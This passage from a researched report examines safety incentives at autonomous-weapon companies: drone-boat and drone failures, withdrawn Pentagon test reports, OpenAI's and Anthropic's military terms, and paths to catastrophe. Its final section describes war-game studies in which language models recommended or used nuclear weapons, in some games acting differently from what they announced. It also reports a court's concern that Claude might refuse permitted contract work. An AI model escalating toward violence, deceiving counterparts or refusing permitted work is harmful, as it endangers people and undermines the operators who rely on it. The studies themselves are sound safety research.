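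Testing has limits that more staff wouldn't remove. If a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights, 100 test flights have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault. It takes about 3,000 flights to raise that chance to 95 percent, and a software update could mean repeating them. Test offices also can't run trials against a rival's real air defences.

### The withdrawn test reports

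On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a military identity card to see them, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times. The Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

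The concern is plausible, since the reports often described weapons' shortcomings. But it is a better reason to withhold future reports than to remove old ones, which anyone could have copied years ago. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says that a 1983 law requires the office to produce unclassified reports and a 2011 law requires the department to post them online. The Pentagon also took the reports down briefly after the September 2001 attacks, but it still gave printed copies to the press.

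Officials with the right access card can still read the reports, so the buyer has lost little information. Journalists, voters and independent experts have lost information they could use to press the Pentagon to repair faults. Restricting the reports also weakens the incentive that reputation gives a company, because other customers are less likely to hear about its failures.

### Outside the United States

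The *Boyle* test protects a contractor only if the United States approved the specifications. On its face, it does not protect an American company that sells a drone of its own design directly to Ukraine's army, although a court might dismiss a lawsuit on other grounds. Companies that work in a war zone may also be liable under local law. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 2026 that the Pentagon had advised contractors in 2008 to study the laws of the countries where they would operate.

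British soldiers have more room to sue their own government than Americans do. Human Rights Watch reports that the UK Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence. But the court kept the ministry's immunity for high-level policy and for decisions in the heat of battle, and that immunity would probably cover most uses of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch thought victims who couldn't win in the United States, where courts are unusually open to such claims, were unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

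Foreign buyers may also know less about the weapons they choose. A country that imports American weapons could once read about some of their faults in the public reports, but now depends more on what the Pentagon or the seller will share. An army at war can also learn from its soldiers, who see every day which drones fail. They quickly learn about jamming and bad batteries, but they learn much less about what a drone hit after they lost contact with it.

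## How companies building autonomous weapons have behaved

Most of what the public knows about safety at weapon start-ups comes from journalists. The companies are private and publish few accounts, and the Pentagon has taken its test reports off the public web. Soldiers, sailors and former employees have told reporters about drones that crashed and boats that stopped, and some of the companies have responded at length.

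### Contracts and valuations

Anduril Industries, a Californian company founded in 2017, makes drones, interceptors and Lattice, software that coordinates many unmanned machines at once. Investors valued it at $30.5bn in June 2025. In May 2026 it raised another $5bn at twice that valuation, $61bn, according to CNA's *US defense firm Anduril raises $5 billion*. Jeans and Wang (2026) reported in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* that in July it was discussing a further round at about $100bn. An October offer to buy $1.3bn of shares from its employees valued it at $90bn, according to Dina (2026) in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. That is about 41 times its 2025 revenue of $2.2bn, a price that makes sense only if the company keeps growing very fast.

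Other start-ups are smaller but have also raised large sums:

| Company | Latest valuation found | Recent investment |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | $90bn (October 2026) | $5bn in May 2026 |
| Helsing, a European maker of military AI and drones | $18bn (July 2026) | $1.8bn in July 2026 |
| Saronic, which makes drone boats | $4bn (August 2025) | Not found |
| Mach Industries | $1.8bn (June 2026) | Not found |
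| Shield AI | Not found | $1.5bn in March 2026 |

The figures for Helsing, Mach and Shield AI come from *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site CFi.CN. The article also put venture investment in defence technology at over $12bn for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Government contracts are growing too, but unevenly. Anduril's recent wins included a $2bn contract with US special forces for defences against drones and a $1.1bn contract with Australia for underwater drones, according to *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025). Saronic had earned at least $20m from prototype agreements by August 2025 but had yet to announce a major contract, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). Saronic's investors were therefore paying mostly for orders it hadn't won.

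Most arms manufacturers bid for a project and receive money in advance. Anduril promised to develop its products first and sell them afterwards, so its investors pay for any extra trials, and a delay postpones its first sale. But it can run those trials without an official's approval, and its own money is at risk if the product turns out badly.

### Venture capital and speed

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks venture capital changes both the weapons and the armies that buy them. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, Schwarz (2025) described venture capital as a powerful new actor in military affairs. Its investment in US defence start-ups doubled between 2019 and 2022. In *Beware the Hype*, a brief for defence policymakers, Schwarz argued that venture funds need start-ups to grow quickly to make high returns, and that moving fast and breaking things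 is dangerous where technology helps to make life-and-death decisions. In an article republished by Asia Times, she wrote that the funds also need armed forces to accept the same speed and willingness to take risks, which makes the funds political actors as well as financial ones.

Growth matters so much to a venture fund because one large success may have to make up for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $100m into each of ten weapon start-ups and wants to turn its $1bn into $3bn. If seven go bankrupt and two return only the $100m invested in each, the tenth has to return $2.8bn. A start-up that goes bankrupt after a serious accident costs the fund $100m, the same as one that goes bankrupt because it grew too slowly. The fund may therefore prefer an early launch with some risk of disaster to a year of trials during which a rival gets ahead.

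This pressure should ease once a company has succeeded. If an accident cut Anduril's value by a tenth, its owners would lose $9bn, enough to pay for a great many trials. Having more money coming in should also help, since US companies that did had fewer injured workers. But the metal mines became more dangerous when high prices gave operators a reason to hurry, and a weapon start-up in 2026 has that incentive as well as plenty of cash.

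Schwarz has identified a plausible incentive, but nobody seems to have compared the safety records of venture-funded arms companies and older ones. Boeing, which is not venture-funded, also rushed the 737 MAX. The Pentagon has its own reasons for wanting drones quickly, including the war in Ukraine and the fear of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, so it is hard to tell how much of its impatience comes from investors.

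### Drone boats

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise. More than a dozen that relied on Anduril's Lattice software rejected their instructions and stopped, and crews worked until nine the next morning towing them to shore. The Wall Street Journal first reported the failure that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of its article. In a routine report after the exercise, four sailors complained of safety violations and said that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software settings were not corrected at once.

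The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes a blog post in which Anduril said it had fixed the software fault before testing resumed. Anduril added that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions, so they are the right place for such problems to appear.

Stopping is sensible for a boat that can't use its instructions, although a motionless boat endangers others nearby. The fault looks like a normal part of development. The sailors' complaint that Anduril's staff misled them is more worrying, because a customer can guard only against dangers it knows about. If the staff did mislead them, more testing would not have solved that problem.

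Two accidents that summer involved boats from other companies. In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and its rival BlackSea Technologies the other. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment.

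DefenseScoop first reported the capsizing, and Reuters first reported the collision. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20m with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris's head of autonomous software said the company stood behind its product's safety.

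The collision harmed nobody and happened in a test, so it is weak evidence about safety spending. It does show that no single company has much reason to test the connection between two suppliers' products. Each supplier gains by testing its own part, but if the connection fails, either of them may lose the contract, or neither may. The capsizing is harder to excuse, because the people in the support boat depended on the drone's engine staying off or under control. A mechanical cut-off during towing might have prevented it, but nobody has published what precautions the Navy and BlackSea took.

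### Altius and Ghost

In November 2025 a US military plane released an Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out surveillance or attacks, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force summary of the tests. Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those flights. Reuters couldn't find out how many had failed, so it's unclear whether Altius crashes unusually often for a drone in development.

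Reuters also reported that the Pentagon announced a further purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50m, on the day of the Air Force demonstration. The purchase probably wasn't a reward for failure. EnvZone's *Anduril Industries Wins $50M Air Force Contract for ALTIUS-600 Drone Systems* (2025) gives an earlier date, 21 October, for what appears to be the same contract. Even if Reuters has the right date, officials must have settled the terms before they saw the crashes. The contract also covers testing, training and support, which are reasonable purchases for a drone that still has faults.

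The Altius drone's longer history is less favourable to Anduril. The company has described the drone as ready for battle, and sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023. Soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the drones crashed and missed their targets. The problems were bad enough that Ukrainian forces stopped using Altius in 2024, according to *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, TechCrunch's summary of the Journal's reporting. Anduril still kept selling the drone. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30m contract to send more to Ukraine, and in August Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, delivered Taiwan's first batch in person.

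A company can hardly describe failures in combat as part of development if it has told buyers that the product is finished. However, Anduril says that Russian jamming reduced the hit rates of many drones, whatever their make, to only 10 to 15 percent, so its own drones may not have been unusually bad. The British defence ministry said Ukraine's navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had received. Outsiders can't verify how well the drones performed, because Ukraine treats the performance of weapons as a state secret and Taiwan's army declined to comment. Anduril probably oversold an immature drone. Ukrainian soldiers were the ones at risk if it failed, and they stopped using it, as the theory predicts.

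Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, had similar trouble but a better outcome. Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 early in the war, and Russian jamming caused many of their flights to fail. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how jamming and terrain would affect the drones. Its engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units and delivered a redesigned model, the Ghost X, in December 2023. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an army exercise in Germany. Anduril traced the fault to a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. An army spokesman praised the drone's performance but said it needed better power management in extreme cold. Apart from the crash happening so close to soldiers, this looks like normal development.

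### The case for failing early

In the blog post, Anduril admitted "we do fail … a lot". It said more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that reporters had taken a handful of failures out of context. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, blamed older arms companies for the bad press and told Albergotti they were "gonna fight dirty".

Whoever tipped off the reporters, an explosion on a test range is better than one on a battlefield, as Hart put it in *Yes Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*. Her article defends Anduril and credits the same approach with helping America build better weapons than the Soviet Union. Hart is not neutral, since she has written a book with a senior executive of Palantir, another defence technology company. But the newsletter Defense Tech Signals, which was more critical of Anduril, also accepted that test failures are part of developing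 weapons. A company that never records a failure may be avoiding difficult tests.

Anduril says that while it was preparing to demonstrate its Altius drone to a customer, routine checks at another site showed that a software fault could make the launch tube recoil dangerously. It paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. The only account of this comes from Anduril, but if it is accurate, the company was willing to briefly delay a customer demonstration for safety.

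Another failure in August 2025 fits the company's argument reasonably well. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, an unmanned fighter jet, before a planned test flight. A nail apparently caused the damage, according to The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*. The jet flew that October. A damaged engine costs Anduril money and harms nobody else, so the company has a strong incentive to prevent it.

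The other failure threatened outsiders when an Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, crashed during a test in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres. According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), Luckey replied that the fire covered 0.0002 percent of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, has over 200 fires a year from established weapons. If the percentage is right, the site covers 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon, so he may have been counting the airspace in which drones can fly. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is more useful because it suggests that fires are a normal hazard of weapons testing. To judge whether Anduril was careless, we would need to know how dry the ground was that day and whether a fire crew was standing by.

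Anduril's argument is weakest where it defends selling weapons early. The blog post cites the view that an 85 percent solution today is "infinitely better" than a perfect one that comes too late. That may be true if the remaining flaws only keep some drones from taking off, but it is much less obvious if they also cause some to hit the wrong building.

Investors don't seem to have minded the failures. Anduril's valuation doubled within six months of the November reports, though CNA attributes much of the enthusiasm for defence companies to the war between the United States and Iran. Some officials had doubts. Albergotti cites a report that Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, wondered aloud whether Anduril was a real company or only made "toys". Anduril kept receiving contracts and money, so any harm from the bad publicity was too small to see from outside.

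### The missing figure

No company in this market appears to publish what it spends on safety. Anduril's blog post is unusually detailed, but it gives the number of engineers and tests rather than the amount spent. If each of its 200 test engineers costs $300,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total is $60m, or just under 3 percent of its 2025 revenue. Those engineers mostly test whether the products work, and nobody outside the company knows how much of their time is spent on preventing harm to bystanders.

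The reported failures are also a skewed sample. Reporters learned of them from people who use the weapons, who notice when a boat stops or a drone falls near them. None of the cases involves a civilian killed by mistake or two countries' systems reacting to each other. The theory predicts that firms underinvest most in preventing those events, so the cases can neither confirm nor refute its main prediction. They mostly concern the kind of safety that buyers care about, and even there they show only one product that may have gone on sale too soon.

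### Pledges against autonomous weapons

Some technology companies promised to stay out of the autonomous weapons market. In 2017 Elon Musk signed an open letter by company founders that urged the United Nations to act against autonomous weapons. The next year he signed a pledge by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology. The signatories promised not to "participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use of lethal autonomous weapons".

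In early 2026, two of Elon Musk's companies, SpaceX and xAI, entered the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported by Futurism. The contest has five phases, from software to live trials, and the sources expected the swarms to do more than reconnaissance. SpaceX had previously sold launches and satellite services to the military, but not weapons.

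Whether Musk broke his pledge depends partly on who chooses the targets. The swarm would clearly count as an autonomous weapon if a person names an area and the drones choose targets inside it, but it might not if a person picks each target by voice. The pledge also ruled out supporting the development of such weapons, and a swarm that can follow spoken orders in formation is a large step towards one. The pledge included no inspections or penalties, so he risked little beyond embarrassment.

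Google's AI company DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed the 2018 pledge. That year, after staff protested against a military contract, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later, without needing any outside body's approval. In a blog post with another executive, Hassabis argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google said it would still respect international law and human rights, and removing the promise does not in itself mean that it is building weapons.

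Ryan Gariepy founded the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics in 2009, committed it to an international campaign against autonomous weapons in 2014, and signed the 2017 letter. In July 2026 he was still arguing, in The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*, that the technology fails in unexpected ways. He asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email. Clearpath's commitment was easier to keep because the company had other customers for its robots.

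Newer companies have taken the opposite approach. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up launched in 2024, is developing humanlike robots that carry weapons. It says it has a $24m contract with the Pentagon and has tested its robots in Ukraine. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, wants to reduce human involvement gradually where speed matters, and says that refusing to arm robots makes no sense because China and Russia don't refuse. His argument matches the race models, in which one competitor's restraint achieves little. Pathak also believes that armed robots will protect civilians by being more precise. If he is right, there is no dangerous side effect for his company to neglect, but he has a strong financial reason to believe this.

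### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon in early 2026 on the condition that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce this partly by running its models only in data centres. The company reasoned that a weapon that makes its own decisions in battle needs a model on board, because an enemy can cut its connection to the data centre.

Transformer describes gaps that critics found in this reasoning. Drones in Ukraine often use a small on-board program to recognise a target and leave the rest to computers elsewhere. OpenAI's models could therefore plan an attack from a data centre even if another program made the final choice. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that OpenAI's monitoring software couldn't detect whether a human had reviewed a strike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the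 company doesn't get to make operational decisions about how the Pentagon uses its technology.

The terms require human control only where the law or Pentagon policy requires it. The policy in force at the time called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and banned no category of weapon. By July 2026 officials were rewriting it under an order from President Trump to speed up the military's use of AI. In its own principles, published that month, OpenAI promised not to support systems that use force without "appropriate levels of human authorization", a phrase close to the Pentagon's. If the Pentagon loosens its policy, OpenAI's promise may also become weaker.

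OpenAI lost a leading robotics expert over the agreement, one of a handful of people across the industry who resigned over military work. Protesters also left body bags outside its San Francisco office. Skilled staff can therefore put some pressure on an AI company, though they didn't stop this deal.

### Anthropic's refusal and the sanction

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic said in a court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It kept those two although a contract worth up to $200m was at stake.

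Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because current models are unreliable. Amodei, its chief executive, said the weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. According to Transformer, the company also reportedly pitched for the same drone-swarm contest as SpaceX. Whether a model is reliable enough is a safety judgement, and Anthropic was probably better placed than the Pentagon to make it.

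The government's response went well beyond choosing another supplier. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The label had previously been reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court:

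| Law | Source of the risk it covers | Latest ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | An "adversary" | A federal judge in California struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon may not enforce it |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | "Any person" | An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and exclude it from its contracts |

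In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she noted Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology only days before he called the company a danger. The military also kept using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran after the designation, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

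The majority in Washington did not dispute her conclusions about the other law, but read this one more broadly. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make it refuse work the contract allowed. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

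The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Military contractors have to remove its products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary, on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

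Anthropic's refusal contradicts the claim that companies always put sales before safety. The sanction supports another part of the argument, that being careful can lower a company's chance of winning business. In this case, the customer lowered Anthropic's chance of winning other contracts as well as the one in dispute.

The Pentagon also had a legitimate concern, because an army can't rely on a weapon that might not carry out an order in battle if its maker disagrees with the mission. But a limit the maker builds in is one of the few safeguards that could protect people the army overlooks. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's interpretation could apply to every government contractor. If so, a drone company that added a limit the Pentagon hadn't requested might risk the same treatment. Anthropic could survive the loss because most of its customers are outside the military, but a start-up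 that sells only to armed forces would have no other customers.

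## Whether autonomous weapons could lead to an existential catastrophe

The failures at Anduril and its rivals endangered, at most, the people nearby. Weapons like these would have to set off something much larger, such as a war between nuclear powers, to contribute to an existential catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for charitable donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", meaning that they could worsen existing dangers, including great-power war, nuclear war and loss of control over advanced AI.

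Even a nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. The 2020 Future of Life Institute essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* estimated that a large one would likely kill 1 to 7 billion people in the first year. The higher figure would have left several hundred million people alive. Extinction or permanent collapse would require something more, such as a famine that kept killing people after the first year or survivors who never rebuilt.

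The essay also says that early autonomous weapons may be dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well. A firm could run more trials to reduce the risk that its drone mistakes a bus for an army truck. But if a drone already kills exactly the people its user wants dead, more trials would only make it better at killing them. Firms can underinvest in preventing mistakes, but no amount of ordinary safety spending would remove the danger from a weapon that does what its user wants.

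### Machines that react faster than commanders

Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with autonomous boats. One boat mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the other side's boats fire back within a second, and nearby missile batteries join in. By the time an admiral hears about it, both countries have lost ships and each has reason to think the other attacked on purpose.

The Future of Life Institute essay argues that military competition makes an existential catastrophe from autonomous weapons more likely. An army wants to know what its own weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict them can exploit them. Designers therefore have a reason to make weapons faster and less predictable, and when two such systems meet, nobody can know how they will react to each other.

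Some analysts call the result a "flash war", a term used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by more than 5 percent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, but there is no equivalent mechanism that could halt two hostile navies.

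Automated defences have already fired on the wrong targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Soon after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his plane. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The incident did not escalate, partly because both sides were under the same command and could quickly work out what had happened.

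In a war game run by RAND, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at recognizing when an opponent is signaling that it wants to de-escalate. One war game can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen.

Past incidents give some reason to doubt that mistakes at sea or in the air usually grow into wars. In 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and no larger war followed. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A critic who replied to the institute's essay similarly argued that an incident is less likely to escalate if few people die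 at the start. But Trump had hours to think, and faster weapons could leave leaders without that time.

Safety spending would partly reduce this risk, since a company could make its boat better at telling a manoeuvre from an attack. However, two boats can each work as designed and still start a battle, and the navies decide how quickly their boats may return fire.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

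In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) made the deliberately optimistic assumption that autonomous weapons would comply with basic military ethics and harm no more civilians than conventional warfare does. They still expected more wars, because leaders face political backlash when their own soldiers die, and using machines would reduce that backlash.

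Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought two equally strong powers might start small clashes that could grow into a larger war. They also thought a strong state could invade a weak one with less protest at home, and that the weak state, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. They argued that the danger grows as autonomous weapons improve and that better engineering cannot remove it.

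The critic of the institute's essay disagreed, arguing that governments go to war mainly over national interests and that history doesn't show that more precise weapons make them much more willing to fight. If so, greater precision and fewer soldiers in danger should mean fewer deaths. The critic calculated that if automation prevented a quarter of the 87,000 deaths a year in wars involving states, a figure from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years.

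That saving is large, but a very small increase in the risk of nuclear war would cancel it. If such a war would kill a billion people, autonomous weapons would only have to raise its probability over those thirty years by 0.065 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500, which is too small a change to measure. The essay estimates the expected deaths from a range of probabilities for nuclear war, but gives no method for arriving at those probabilities, so the estimate adds little.

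On this path, the danger comes from weapons that work well. If Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right, a company that spent enough to ensure its drones never hit a bystander would save lives in each war, but might also make it easier to win voters' support for the next one.

### Swarms as weapons of mass killing

The Future of Life Institute essay argues that some small drones should count as weapons of mass destruction, because one person could release thousands of them without an army to operate them. It assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of them fail, then doubles the cost to pay for delivery. That comes to $400 per death, or $40m to kill 100,000 people. The drones for such an attack could plausibly fit in one shipping container.

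The same assumptions suggest that swarms alone could not kill everyone. Killing eight billion people at two drones each would take 16 billion drones, more than ten times the number of smartphones sold in a year, and people would hide once the attacks began. A swarm could contribute to an existential catastrophe by provoking a larger war or by helping a government crush all resistance, but either route would require further steps.

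The critic doubted that an attack on even one city would work as described. At the time, $100 drones had a range of about 100 metres. Longer-range drones flying at 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away, and the first explosions would warn everyone else. Most people are inside a building or a vehicle at any moment, and the batteries would soon run out. The critic also thought only a state could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines.

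The war in Ukraine has weakened the objection about range by showing that attackers can bring short-range drones to their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries that were driven close to Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, and attacked the bombers parked there. But the attack took a state agency about eighteen months to prepare, and it used roughly a thousandth as many drones as in the essay's example.

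A drone swarm that massacres the people its user selected is working as intended, so this danger also comes mostly from weapons that work. The exception is an attack with stolen drones. A maker could lock each drone so that it works only with its owner's codes, but it has little financial reason to do so unless the buyer asks. The lock would not stop a government that ordered the massacre itself.

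### False alarms and nuclear command

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

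Both alarms ended because a person doubted the machine. Better engineering would make false alarms rarer, but real attacks are even rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gives a false alarm once in ten years and that a real attack comes once in a thousand. About 99 percent of its alarms would be false. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, a machine that answered every alarm with missiles would start far fewer accidental wars, but about 91 percent of its launches would still be responses to false alarms.

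States have strong reasons not to build such a machine. A mistaken launch would probably provoke retaliation against the government responsible, and few leaders want to give up their most important decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check these promises.

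A state that fears losing all its nuclear weapons in the first few minutes of an attack has more reason to let machines react than one that trusts its submarines to survive and can wait an hour to check an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the ability to strike back after an attack, known as a second-strike capability, as the fundamental factor in how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. The article also suggests that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, may fade as people gain experience with AI.

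Nuclear arsenals already include some autonomy. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo designed to cross an ocean and strike the US coast after an American first strike. It has to avoid defences by itself because communicating under water is difficult. The paper also notes that an AI could advise people on whether to escalate even if it had no connection to any launcher.

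### War games with AI models

Several researchers have tested what advice today's AI models might give. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 nuclear crises as the leaders of two invented states. In each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

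At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a player threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level in the games it played:

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
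| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading for GPT-5.2, which never chose all-out war. Both of its all-out wars came from a rule Payne added to imitate accidents, which gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more aggressive one. A forum critique of the study, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counted 46 such accidents in 21 games and objected that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Since Payne chose the accident rate, we can't use the game to estimate how often real accidents would happen.

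The 95 percent figure is also the share of games with at least one nuclear use, not the share of decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear use, about 96 percent of games would include at least one. According to the forum critique, Payne's chart shows that the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11 percent of its moves.

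The rules may also have encouraged escalation, because the player who took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. This could partly explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, though Payne suspected that the models' training was responsible.

Payne's most useful finding for safety testing is that GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was. But there were only 21 games, and those with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

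Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with far more data. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country the model was advising and how the crisis was described, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, less than 2 percent of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons. The share that recommended threatening or using them ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

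The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24 percent of them. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore receive quite different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive than experts would be.

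Older experiments point in a similar direction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which all five models tested escalated at first, and a 2025 study with similar results for twelve newer models. Language also made a difference in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

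These results are hard to apply to a real crisis because a simulated war kills nobody. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes a researcher named Zhao, who suspects that AI models may not understand stakes as humans do. That would also be a problem in a real crisis, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the experiments. A more important difference from the simulations is that a real leader would have a great deal to lose and could ignore an AI model's advice.

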